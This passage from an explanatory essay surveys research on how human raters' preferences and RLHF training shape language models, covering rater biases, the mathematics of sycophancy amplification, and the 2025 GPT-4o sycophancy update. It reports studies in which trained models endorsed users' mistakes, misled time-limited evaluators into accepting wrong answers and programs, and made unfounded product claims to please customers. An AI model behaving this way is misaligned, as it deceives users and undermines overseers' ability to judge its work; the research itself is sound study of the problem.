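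Learning the unstated part of people's judgement may also take a lot of data. On two tasks that involved rewards for good answers to questions, the full model had no detectable advantage over the criteria and suspect features when trained on an eighth of the examples. When it was trained on all the examples, about 20,000 per task, its AUC was 0.013 higher on one task and 0.006 higher on the other, and the advantage was still growing.

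Most of these tasks also measure taste or success more than common sense. Readers can upvote a meaningless story, and the person who asked a maths question may accept a wrong answer. Programs that checked for mathematical correctness were barely better than chance at predicting which answers people accepted. The study is good evidence that choices can contain more than people manage to write down, but much weaker evidence that the additional part is a sense of what is absurd or unsupported.

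### Whether it is easier to learn what to reject

Learning to reject nonsense might be easier than learning taste. Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that people's positive preferences depend too much on context for comparisons to encode them. The criteria for a good answer also affect one another, since the right amount of detail depends on the reader's expertise, which also changes what counts as concise. Cheng thinks more data wouldn't help, because each comparison reduces all of this to a single choice.

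Cheng thinks prohibitions are different from comparisons. An answer either breaks a rule such as "Don't invent citations" or doesn't, and people can check this without settling what the ideal answer is. The rule also stays the same from one user to the next. Two comparisons can conflict, but each new prohibition rules out more bad answers without letting any back in. With enough prohibitions, any answer still allowed should be acceptable. Cheng draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who pointed out that one counterexample can refute a general claim but no number of confirming cases can prove it.

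The paper reports no new experiments. It cites research in which training that only penalised wrong answers matched standard reinforcement learning on maths problems. Cheng's explanation is that a base model already gives some probability to good answers, so removing the bad ones makes the good ones more likely. This is plausible and fits the evidence that training often brings out abilities a model already has. But the maths results may not apply to empty advice, which no program can check.

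The way reward models work gives Cheng's argument some support that the paper doesn't mention. Suppose a rater has to pick the better of two bad answers, one saying that eating a sock calms the mind and the other that it restores energy. The reward model learns only the gap between their rewards, so the choice doesn't record that both are unacceptable. A rater who could mark each answer as wrong would record that. An ordinary comparison can also show that an answer like these is wrong, but only if the other answer objects to the question.

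A model can obey most prohibitions by rejecting everything. Tk-Instruct, which gave low marks to both profound and empty sentences, would not break a rule against praising nonsense. Developers would have to add a rule against rejecting sensible questions, and someone would then have to judge which questions are sensible. Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may still need positive feedback, and suggests using prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency.

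Some prohibitions also depend on context, such as a rule against recommending a dangerous dose of a painkiller.

Some of Spangher and colleagues' tasks concern posts that moderators removed from Reddit. In a forum for jokes, the written criteria scored 0.904 at predicting removals and the full model scored 0.923, so the criteria captured about 96% of what was predictable. One would expect this result if rejections are easier to put into words than preferences. However, the researchers warn that the figure for the criteria is unstable because much of it comes from a single period.

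The results were less simple for four forums for longer writing. When the researchers fitted one predictor to all four, the written criteria scored only 0.606, against 0.889 for the full model. When they fitted the same criteria to each forum separately, the scores rose to between 0.70 and 0.84. Evidently the criteria could largely express the standards of each forum's moderators, but moderators on different forums weighted them differently, so a prohibition that is easy to state for one forum may not hold in another.

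In science, too, people may need to belong to a group to know which ideas to reject. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) write that long face-to-face contact with other experts teaches scientists what not to read and lets them dismiss fringe work without much agonising. They argue that a language model usually gives the mainstream answer on technical subjects because mainstream science dominates what people have written about those subjects.

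Several models were asked to write up an impossible discovery for a physics journal: the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling towards each other. Only one or two of the models noticed that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that LIGO couldn't detect a system with such a large black hole.

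This is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge than it may appear. The limit on neutron stars is a published fact, so a model that missed it did not lack unwritten knowledge. The prompt was also for an article rather than an opinion, so a model might have recognised the problem and written the article anyway. Knowledge of what LIGO can detect is closer to what people learn by working with the instrument, but they could write that down too, which would make it relational tacit knowledge in Collins's terms.

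Some nonsense therefore falls on the hard side of Cheng's line. The question of why Hillary Clinton went to jail contains a false claim that a rater can look up and mark as wrong. To reject "fiduciary intensity", a rater has to know that company lawyers use no such measure and that the phrase isn't a reasonable new description of something they care about. A company lawyer could probably make that judgement in seconds without being able to give a rule for it, but most people who rate chatbot answers for a living couldn't make it.

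## What raters reward when they compare answers

A rater who doesn't know that "fiduciary intensity" is a meaningless term may well prefer the answer that builds a scoring system around it. A company lawyer could make the same choice because she is hurrying through a long queue of comparisons, or because she notices the flaw but still likes the more obliging answer. The training data would record the same winner in all three cases. Sources and expertise would help a rater who can't tell which answer is right, and more time would help one who doesn't check, but neither would do much for one who knowingly prefers a less accurate answer.

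### Mistakes in a confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, studied what affects a rater's overall judgement. They hired native English speakers through Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and showed them 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. A separate group checked each text for ten kinds of error. A refusal to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misreported source material lowered it much less.

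This may mean that raters cared little about facts, or that they overlooked many of the errors. The people marking errors agreed less about facts (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). Inconsistent marking makes a kind of error look less important to the overall score than it is.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority, and checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. Crowdworkers marking errors found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and missed more in assertive answers. The crowdworkers thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found that they contained fewer. The researchers noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong.

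The crowdworkers were asked to look for errors, so they probably didn't miss them out of indifference to the truth. Either they couldn't recognise the errors or they didn't check carefully enough, and we can't tell which from the study. The researchers decided for themselves what counted as an error, and they admit their marking isn't strictly unbiased. Still, a BS detector is supposed to catch unsupported confidence, and in this study a confident tone made people less likely to notice mistakes.

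Answers that people perceived as more assertive tended to receive higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. The researchers couldn't determine whether the assertive tone raised the scores or whether better answers seemed more assertive.

### Certainty and doubt

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that raters slightly preferred plain statements to both emphatic claims, such as "I'm 100% certain", and expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure". They studied four public datasets, one of which is labelled synthetic. Emphatic phrases appeared in 2.72% of the texts that raters chose and 2.95% of those they rejected. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones.

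People take a plain statement as a sign of confidence, so a model can sound certain just by leaving out its doubts. In one study, 25 participants saw hard questions about capital cities and only the opening words of a chatbot's answers. They relied on the chatbot nearly 90% of the time when it began plainly, about as often as when it began emphatically. When it began by expressing doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

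The raters had a small bias against answers that expressed doubt, but a reward model trained on these datasets had a much larger one. It gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. The test used fragments such as "I think it's" rather than full answers like those in the training data, so the scores may exaggerate the model's bias on ordinary text.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found a larger effect in one of the same datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. They trained a program to find recurring differences between the two answers in a pair and had a language model describe each difference. They estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of winning, after adjusting for length. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered that chance by 14 percentage points, while giving direct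 advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised it by 7 points. These raters tended to mark down clarifying questions, even though asking one was the sensible response in the painkiller example.

Preferring a direct answer can be good judgement. InstructGPT was wrong to hedge about a cannonball hitting a pumpkin, and a rater would have been right to reject that answer. Neither study recorded whether the doubt expressed in an answer was justified. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, because they expected people to judge those answers mainly by correctness. Raters' instructions matter too, since OpenAI had asked InstructGPT's raters to reward humility.

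People can also learn to value doubt. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 25 people won a point for relying on a chatbot's correct answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. After each round they learned whether they had decided well. The chatbot expressed doubt only when it was wrong, and after about 20 rounds participants almost never relied on answers that expressed doubt. Over all 50 rounds they made the right decision 97% of the time. Raters seldom get this kind of feedback, so they have little chance to discover that an answer that expressed doubt would have served the user better.

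### Length and layout

Raters may also reward features that have little to do with truth, the best known being length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three datasets and found that the preferred answer was slightly more likely to be the longer one in each. Only the dataset from WebGPT, OpenAI's web-searching model, contained choices by hired raters. The others used votes on a technical forum and automatically generated preferences.

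The reward models relied on length more heavily than raters' slight preference for longer answers would suggest. For the model trained on WebGPT's comparisons, scores had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length, and it predicted raters' choices correctly 61.5% of the time. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers didn't win more often, its accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

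This result counts against the idea that careful raters are enough. WebGPT's raters had both time and sources, yet this reward model learned little from their choices beyond a preference for length. The choices did contain more information than that, since a different change to the training reduced the correlation with length to 0.35 while keeping accuracy at 62.5%. Singhal and colleagues attribute the bias mainly to the reward models, and note that a longer answer may be better because it is more informative.

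Layout has a similar effect. Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 points among users of Arena, a platform where people compare language models, after adjusting for length. In Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 points. But an estimated 18% of those people preferred paragraphs, so a language model trained on a single reward model would give them the format they like less.

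Arena corrects its rankings for style by adding differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula, which then estimates how often one model would beat another if their answers had the same style. This makes the ranking a better guide to content, but it doesn't show whether voters checked the content. The correction can also remove some real quality, since formatting can make an answer more useful, as a numbered list does when explaining how to change a tyre.

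### What different groups reward

Some of Arena's votes are better evidence that people wanted something other than sound advice. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, the largest effect that Movva and colleagues found there. In the pairs that differed most on refusal, one model had correctly refused a toxic request and the other had often produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe content. They had asked for it themselves, so lack of knowledge can't explain their choice. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points.

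When a model on Arena falsely claimed that it could generate images, instead of admitting that it couldn't, its answer's chance of winning fell by only 3 points.

Other preferences also changed direction between groups. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Reddit users favoured answers that took a critical stance and emphasised bad consequences, while people in Community Alignment preferred optimistic answers that left out criticism, by 12 points. Reddit data would therefore be more useful than Community Alignment data to a developer who wants a model to tell people when a plan is foolish, although Reddit users also favoured definitive, unqualified answers by 8 points.

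All these figures are correlations, and a simple description of what raters prefer can hide good judgement. In Community Alignment, an answer's chance of winning was 34 points lower when it mentioned environmental sustainability. The researchers read the answers and found that sustainability had nothing to do with what the users had asked. Hostility to the environment is a less likely explanation, since three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The raters had noticed that the answers didn't fit the situation, which is part of common-sense judgement, but a reward model could wrongly learn to penalise the topic itself.

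### Agreement with the user

If raters prefer agreement, their feedback could especially weaken a model's BS detector, because pushing back means disagreeing with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and measured how well each feature predicted the rater's choice.

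Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, although no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. The analysis estimated each feature's effect with the others held constant, so the preference for agreement wasn't due only to users being right. But this conclusion depends on how well GPT-4 could judge truthfulness, and the researchers didn't report the effect separately for users who were right and users who were wrong.

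Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, made that distinction. They used a language model to sort users' claims into categories such as valid, invalid and contested, and to grade how far each answer agreed. On 299 test examples, the model's labels for whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched those of most human judges 92% of the time. For each dataset, they took the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the percentage in which people preferred the less agreeable one. A positive figure in the table means people tended to favour agreement.

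| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers imagining they were the user | Users of the site | Annotators in five countries |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Low-stakes claims | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| High-stakes claims | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

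The overall preference for agreement was weak, and in each dataset the most common result was that both answers agreed equally. Excluding those ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was also appropriate, because people should favour an answer that agrees with a valid claim. These results are evidence against the idea that raters teach models to flatter because they like agreement in general.

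More worryingly, when a user made a mistaken claim about right and wrong or about a relationship, Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, a wider margin than for valid factual claims. They also favoured agreement more when the stakes were high. The crowdworkers favoured it less in those cases, perhaps because they were only imagining that the problem was theirs.

The datasets also contain different questions and answers, so we can't attribute these differences entirely to the raters. In Arena, for instance, raters usually compare answers from two different models, while Community Alignment was set up to study diverse values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions matter too, since someone choosing a favourite model may judge differently from someone asked to consider values.

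### When the advice is about the rater

The effect of having a personal stake is clearer in an experiment where researchers controlled the chatbot's responses. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When users described harmful behaviour, including deceitful and illegal conduct, the models endorsed it 47% of the time, according to Stanford University (2026), where members of the team work.

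In three experiments with 2,405 participants in total, people chatted with either an affirming model or a less affirming one. A single conversation with the affirming model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship in question. But they trusted and preferred chatbots that justified their convictions, as Fortune (2026) reported. One analysis in a 2025 preprint of the study found that affirmation raised the rated quality of the answer by 0.62 points and people's willingness to use the chatbot again by 0.76 points. The effect on willingness to use the chatbot again was smaller when the chatbot was more human-like. Telling participants that the answers came from an AI made no difference, according to The Decoder.

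Many of these people probably thought they were rewarding an accurate answer, even though they seemed to prefer flattery to good advice. In the same analysis, the affirming chatbot raised their belief that they were in the right by 2.1 points, the largest effect on any of the ratings. A preference for agreement can therefore make people less able to tell good advice from bad, and asking them to vote for the most truthful answer might not help much.

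This complicates the case for collecting comparisons from ordinary users. The shop owner knows his situation better than a hired rater does, but he may already want the deal with his supplier to go ahead. A hired rater has less reason to want a particular answer. However, the participants in this study gave their opinion of a single chatbot and didn't compare two answers. Seeing an objection next to the flattery might have made some of them reconsider.

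### When raters recognise the better answer

Sharma and colleagues tested people who had no personal stake. They collected 266 misconceptions and produced two answers to each, one that explained the user's mistake and one that agreed with it. To make the agreeing answers as persuasive as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and used a preference model to choose the best. Five crowdworkers compared each pair without internet access or any other way to check facts.

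The crowdworkers generally preferred the answer that corrected the misconception, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They didn't hold these beliefs themselves, so a wish for flattery doesn't explain their mistakes well. They also couldn't look up the facts. This is the best evidence here that raters sometimes can't tell which answer is correct. However, the researchers call the set of misconceptions a proof of concept, and they judged difficulty by how plausible each one was according to the model Claude 2.

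The persuasive answers also made the test harder than ordinary rating. If people usually pick the correction even against the most persuasive of thousands of misleading answers, they should pick it more often against an average wrong answer. On familiar falsehoods, their choices reflect the judgement that RLHF is meant to pass on.

Raters are also good at noticing gross failures. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different request, and raters scored them below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time. This shows that nearly all the raters were paying attention, but the test was easy, because anyone who reads the request can see that such an answer doesn't fit. The people who marked errors also reported more factual mistakes and contradictions in these misplaced answers, although an answer's truth doesn't depend on what the user asked.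 They seem to have formed a bad impression of the whole answer and then found more faults in it.

It is harder to show that raters could have found the truth but didn't take the time. Hosking and colleagues suspect this, because checking a fact takes far more effort than noticing a refusal. But none of these studies tested raters on the same comparisons with and without sources, or with different amounts of time. If raters who already had sources became more accurate when given only more time, we could attribute the difference to haste. The researchers who checked Hosking's sample caught errors that the crowdworkers missed, but they may have had more relevant knowledge as well as taking more care.

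The same gap in the evidence makes it hard to say how much better experts are as raters. An expert would recognise more false claims in her own field, but she might also prefer a confident tone, particularly outside that field. The experts in Spangher and colleagues' data seemed to apply more explicit standards than online communities did, but that doesn't show how often the experts were right.

### Errors that raters share

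Developers often deal with unreliable raters by collecting several opinions and checking how well they agree. This helps if the raters' mistakes are unrelated, but not if most raters make the same mistake.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that working conditions could produce shared errors of this kind. Many raters work for the same few contractors, with similar pay, schedules and workloads. Some may also label violent or abusive material, or read distressing conversations while comparing answers. The paper proposes that raters under prolonged strain start to favour replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. A model trained on their choices might then reassure a distressed user when it should question the user's beliefs.

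The basic arithmetic is simple. Let p₀ be the chance that raters prefer the comforting answer under normal conditions, f the share of comparisons made under strain, and δ the amount by which strain raises that chance. The chance across the whole dataset is

p = p₀ + f × δ

If raters normally chose the more comforting of two answers 50% of the time, but raters under strain chose it 65% of the time, and a fifth of comparisons came from raters under strain, the comforting answer would win 53% of comparisons overall (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.15). Collecting more comparisons under the same conditions wouldn't bring that figure back to 50%, and later training can magnify even this small advantage.

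An agreement check can miss the problem because it compares raters only with one another. In this example, if all the raters were under strain, 65% would choose the comforting answer, and two raters would agree 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% when they were evenly split. Measured reliability would rise slightly, although the raters' judgement had become more distorted.

Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey research. If raters work in groups of n, and ρ is the correlation between the judgements of people in the same group, then the number of raters has to be divided by

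1 + (n − 1) × ρ

With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so the raters provide about as much evidence as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average less precise, but it doesn't cause or increase the bias, which comes from strain pushing many raters in the same direction.

The numbers in these examples are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the argument as a hypothesis. Most of the public evidence about psychological strain concerns content moderators, and nobody has directly measured how strongly RLHF raters' judgements correlate within a workplace. Stress might also affect people differently, in which case some of the errors would cancel out. The tendency to overlook mistakes in assertive answers is a better-established shared bias, and it doesn't require unusual strain.

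Companies could test the hypothesis that strain leads raters to favour validating answers. If it is right, raters should favour such answers more as they spend more time with distressing material, and the choices of raters who share a workplace should shift together when their workload changes. If their choices stay stable once researchers allow for changes in the prompts, the models and the instructions, strain is probably not an important cause. Outsiders can rarely run this test, because public datasets usually don't record what raters had worked on beforehand, how long they had been working or when they last took a break.

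## What optimising for raters' approval does to a model's answers

Most of the biases in raters' choices are small, but RLHF can amplify them. In the comparisons that Sharma and colleagues analysed, matching the user's beliefs changed an answer's chance of winning by no more than about six percentage points. The last stage of RLHF trains the model to get the highest score it can, rather than to reproduce raters' preferences in proportion, so an agreeable answer that raters choose only slightly more often than another can become the model's usual answer.

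### How a small preference grows

Suppose a user says something false. Before the last stage of training, 30% of the model's answers endorse the mistake and 70% correct it. Suppose also that the reward model scores every endorsing answer 0.5 higher than every correcting one. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 means that raters prefer the endorsing answer 62% of the time.

To work out what training does with this gap, we need to find the model that best meets the training objective. For a single prompt, training maximises the average, over the answers y that the model gives, of

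r(y) − β × log( π(y) / π_start(y) )

The symbols are those of InstructGPT's objective, with the prompt x left out. Now define a new set of probabilities:

π*(y) = π_start(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_start(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the definition gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_start(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this for r(y) in the objective, π_start cancels out, and what remains is

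β log Z − β × average of log( π(y) / π*(y) )

Training can't change the first term, because it doesn't depend on π. The average in the second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two sets are identical, so the best possible model is π*.

If β is 0.25 in the example, the odds of endorsing the mistake start at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Training multiplies them by exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4, which raises them to about 3.2. The model now endorses the mistake 76% of the time, up from 30%, although raters preferred that answer only 62% of the time.

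If the gap had favoured correction by the same amount, training would have divided the odds by 7.4, and the share of endorsing answers would have fallen from 30% to about 5%. Optimisation amplifies the raters' judgement whether it is good or bad. The next table gives the result for several values of β.

| β | Raters favour endorsing, 62% to 38% | Raters favour correcting, 62% to 38% |
|---|---|---|
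| 1 | 41% endorse | 21% endorse |
| 0.5 | 54% | 14% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.3% |

When raters prefer one answer 62% of the time, they choose it about 1.6 times as often as the other. Training raises that ratio to the power 1/β. With β at 1, a model that started out giving two answers equally often would end up giving them in the same proportion as raters choose them. With β at 0.25, training raises the ratio to the fourth power, so even a preference of 56% to 44%, about the size of the largest effects in Sharma and colleagues' analysis, would increase the share of endorsing answers from 30% to 53%.

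InstructGPT was trained with a β of 0.02, which would push the share to almost 100% in any of these cases where raters favour endorsing. Real training stops well short of the ideal solution, so these numbers show the direction of the effect but don't predict its size.

### When agreement rises and when it falls

In practice, some endorsing answers score well and others badly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens in general. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's mistake and 0 if it doesn't. In the ideal solution, the share of endorsing answers changes by

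Cov( A, exp(r/β) ) / Z

The covariance is positive if endorsing answers tend to have larger weights exp(r/β) than correcting ones, among the answers that the starting model would give. So endorsement becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive, and less common when it is negative. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty, so their weight is exp(βr).)

We can check this against the example. If correcting answers have a reward of 0, their weight is 1, and the weight of endorsing answers is 7.39. Z is 0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 × 1, or 2.92. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.39 − 1), or 1.34. Dividing 1.34 by 2.92 gives 0.46, which is the rise in the share of endorsing answers from 30% to 76%.

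The product 0.3 × 0.7 measures how undecided the starting model is. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a model is confident of the facts whatever the user believes, this product is close to zero and the amplification practically disappears. This is reassuring for well-known facts only if training is moderate. If the starting model endorses a mistake in 0.1% of its answers, a β of 0.25 raises the share to just 0.7%. In the ideal solution with InstructGPT's β, the model would endorse it almost every time.

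When β is large, the model stays close to where it started, and endorsement rises if endorsing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. With a smaller β, and so stronger optimisation, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh the average. Suppose that a tenth of endorsing answers are so blatantly wrong that raters choose a correction over them 99 times in 100. The rest are plausible, and raters prefer them to a correction 60% of the time. The blatant errors pull the average reward of endorsing answers slightly below that of corrections. With β at 0.25, training would still raise the share of endorsing answers from 30% to 66%, although the averages alone would predict a fall. Practically all of those endorsing answers would be plausible, so the model would make fewer blatant errors but be wrong more often.

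Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and either added a false suggestion from the user or had the user challenge a correct answer with a remark such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them all. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged a correct answer than when the user suggested a false one.

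These reward models favoured correction on most prompts, which supports the hope that raters' choices contain usable information about what is false. But they favoured the mistake on a large minority of prompts, and more optimisation should make a model worse on those.

The researchers tested this prediction with a simpler form of optimisation, in which a model writes several answers and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. If 30% of a model's answers endorse a mistake and always score higher than the rest, even the best of four will endorse it 76% of the time, since the chance that none of the four does so is 0.7⁴. In the experiment, choosing from more answers increased endorsement on the prompts where endorsement earned a higher reward and reduced it on the others. A version of the model trained with PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, also endorsed mistakes more often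 than the version trained only on demonstrations. But that comparison didn't separate the two groups of prompts, so it is weaker evidence for the prediction.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop the amplification, a penalty subtracted from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the example, the penalty would be 0.5, just enough to cancel the gap. The share of endorsing answers would then stay at 30%, since the correction only prevents training from making the model worse. To apply it, developers must already be able to tell which of the users' beliefs are false, which is the ability they are trying to train into the model. They can avoid this problem for questions with known answers, but not so easily for questions about a business plan or a quarrel between friends.

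They also conjecture that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person will tend to favour answers that share their misconception. Arena's voters, who judge answers to their own questions, did strongly favour agreement with mistaken moral claims. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture by training otherwise identical models, one on ratings from prompt writers and the other on ratings from other people.

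### Whether people can still tell when the model is wrong

A model can gain a high reward by exploiting quirks of the reward model that would not fool a person. Developers would notice such exploits as soon as they read the answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could still judge a model's answers after it had been trained for approval.

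The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Human evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked. They could write and run their own tests.

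The evaluators were better qualified than many raters. The researchers hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to judge the passages, and 10 students with experience of Python programming to judge the programs. They trained all the evaluators, dismissed those who did badly, and paid more for correct verdicts. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and none of them saw the same question twice.

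The researchers trained one model for the passages with a reward learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward learned from votes on Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests. This reward imitated what their evaluators did in a trial run and agreed with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another. The next table compares each model before and after training.

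| | Passages, reward from judgements of arguments | Passages, reward from Arena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the trained models' answers more often, but the answers were hardly more correct. In the worst case, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time when choosing between two options, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

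Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors judging the model's answers after it was trained, so a few gullible people didn't cause the change. Carelessness doesn't explain it either, because the evaluators used their full three minutes on the passages both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

The reward that led to the largest rise in errors came from people who had judged arguments without a time limit. This suggests that giving raters more time may not be enough, but the two rewards for passages were also based on different kinds of judgement, so we can't isolate the effect of time.

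The researchers also repeated the training but rewarded a model only if its answer was right or its program passed every test. This time the answers became more correct, and the rise in wrong answers that evaluators accepted was much smaller, so reinforcement learning itself had not caused the earlier problems. Evaluators' approval of these better models rose only slightly or fell, so a developer who judged the models by approval alone might have chosen one of the worse ones.

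Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, and the tasks were hard to check in the time allowed. The result may not carry over to questions where people can easily recognise a good answer. It is most relevant to the cases that worried Schulman, where raters can't verify what they read.

The researchers also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal state. They adapted a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage its programs, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval. That model may have had no internal signal marking its mistakes, or the method may have missed it.

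### Claims that no longer follow the model's beliefs

A model that gives a wrong answer after training may have lost track of the truth, or it may still represent the truth and say something else. *Machine Bullshit* tries to separate these possibilities by comparing what a model claims with what it appears to believe. The Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

The researchers measure belief by asking the model a multiple-choice question about a statement and recording the probability it gives to the statement being true. They record the claim as 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true, and 0 if it says the statement is false. The index is close to 0 for an honest model, whose claims match its beliefs (a correlation close to 1), and also for a consistent liar, whose claims are the opposite of its beliefs (a correlation close to −1). It approaches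 1 when claims are unrelated to beliefs. This follows Frankfurt, who thought that a liar has to pay attention to the truth in a way that a bullshitter doesn't.

The main experiment takes place in a simulated shop. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a high-resolution screen, but can see only the prices. The assistant has information about three products. The researchers varied what they told the assistant about the cheapest one: that it had the feature, that it didn't, or nothing about the feature. An honest answer would sometimes disappoint the customer. The researchers compared Llama-3-8b, a model from Meta, before and after RLHF aimed at the user's immediate satisfaction.

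| What the assistant was told | Claimed the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the model had no information about whether the product had the feature, it admitted that it didn't know in 62.3% of cases before training, but in only 9.7% after. In terms of the formula for the optimum, training multiplied the odds of an unfounded "yes" by about 21 in these cases and by about 16 when the model had information that the product lacked the feature. The index, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.285.

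The model's measured beliefs changed much less than its claims did. The researchers conclude that it had become less committed to reporting the facts, not confused about them. If they are right, RLHF trained the model to make false claims while leaving its ability to detect them largely intact. Schulman had hoped for the opposite effect, that the same kind of training would lead models to act on the doubts they already had.

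Customers gave the top satisfaction rating to more than 80% of the trained model's answers. But they made worse purchases when the assistant used literally true statements to mislead them, and the loss associated with such statements nearly doubled after training.

There are several reasons to be careful with these results. In the shop, the pleasing answer conflicts with the honest one, and the training rewarded the customer's satisfaction before he could find out what he had bought. (One proposed remedy is to collect the rating after the customer knows the outcome.) In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 different assistants, the same four kinds of bullshit rose by only 8 to 10 points after RLHF, compared with 27 to 58 points in the shop.

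The experiments also rely on language models as judges. One model decided what the assistant had claimed about the feature, a fairly simple reading task. Another decided whether answers contained kinds of bullshit such as empty rhetoric. People barely agree with one another about these kinds, so their counts are less trustworthy than the figures in the table. The measure of belief may also be unreliable, because Kadavath and colleagues found that RLHF can make a model's probabilities too extreme. That could alter the correlation, and so the index, without any change in how honest the model is. The best evidence in the paper is the jump from 20.9% to 84.5%, which doesn't depend on the measure of belief.

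### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The most prominent case outside the laboratory began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished the release on 25 April and realised by 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

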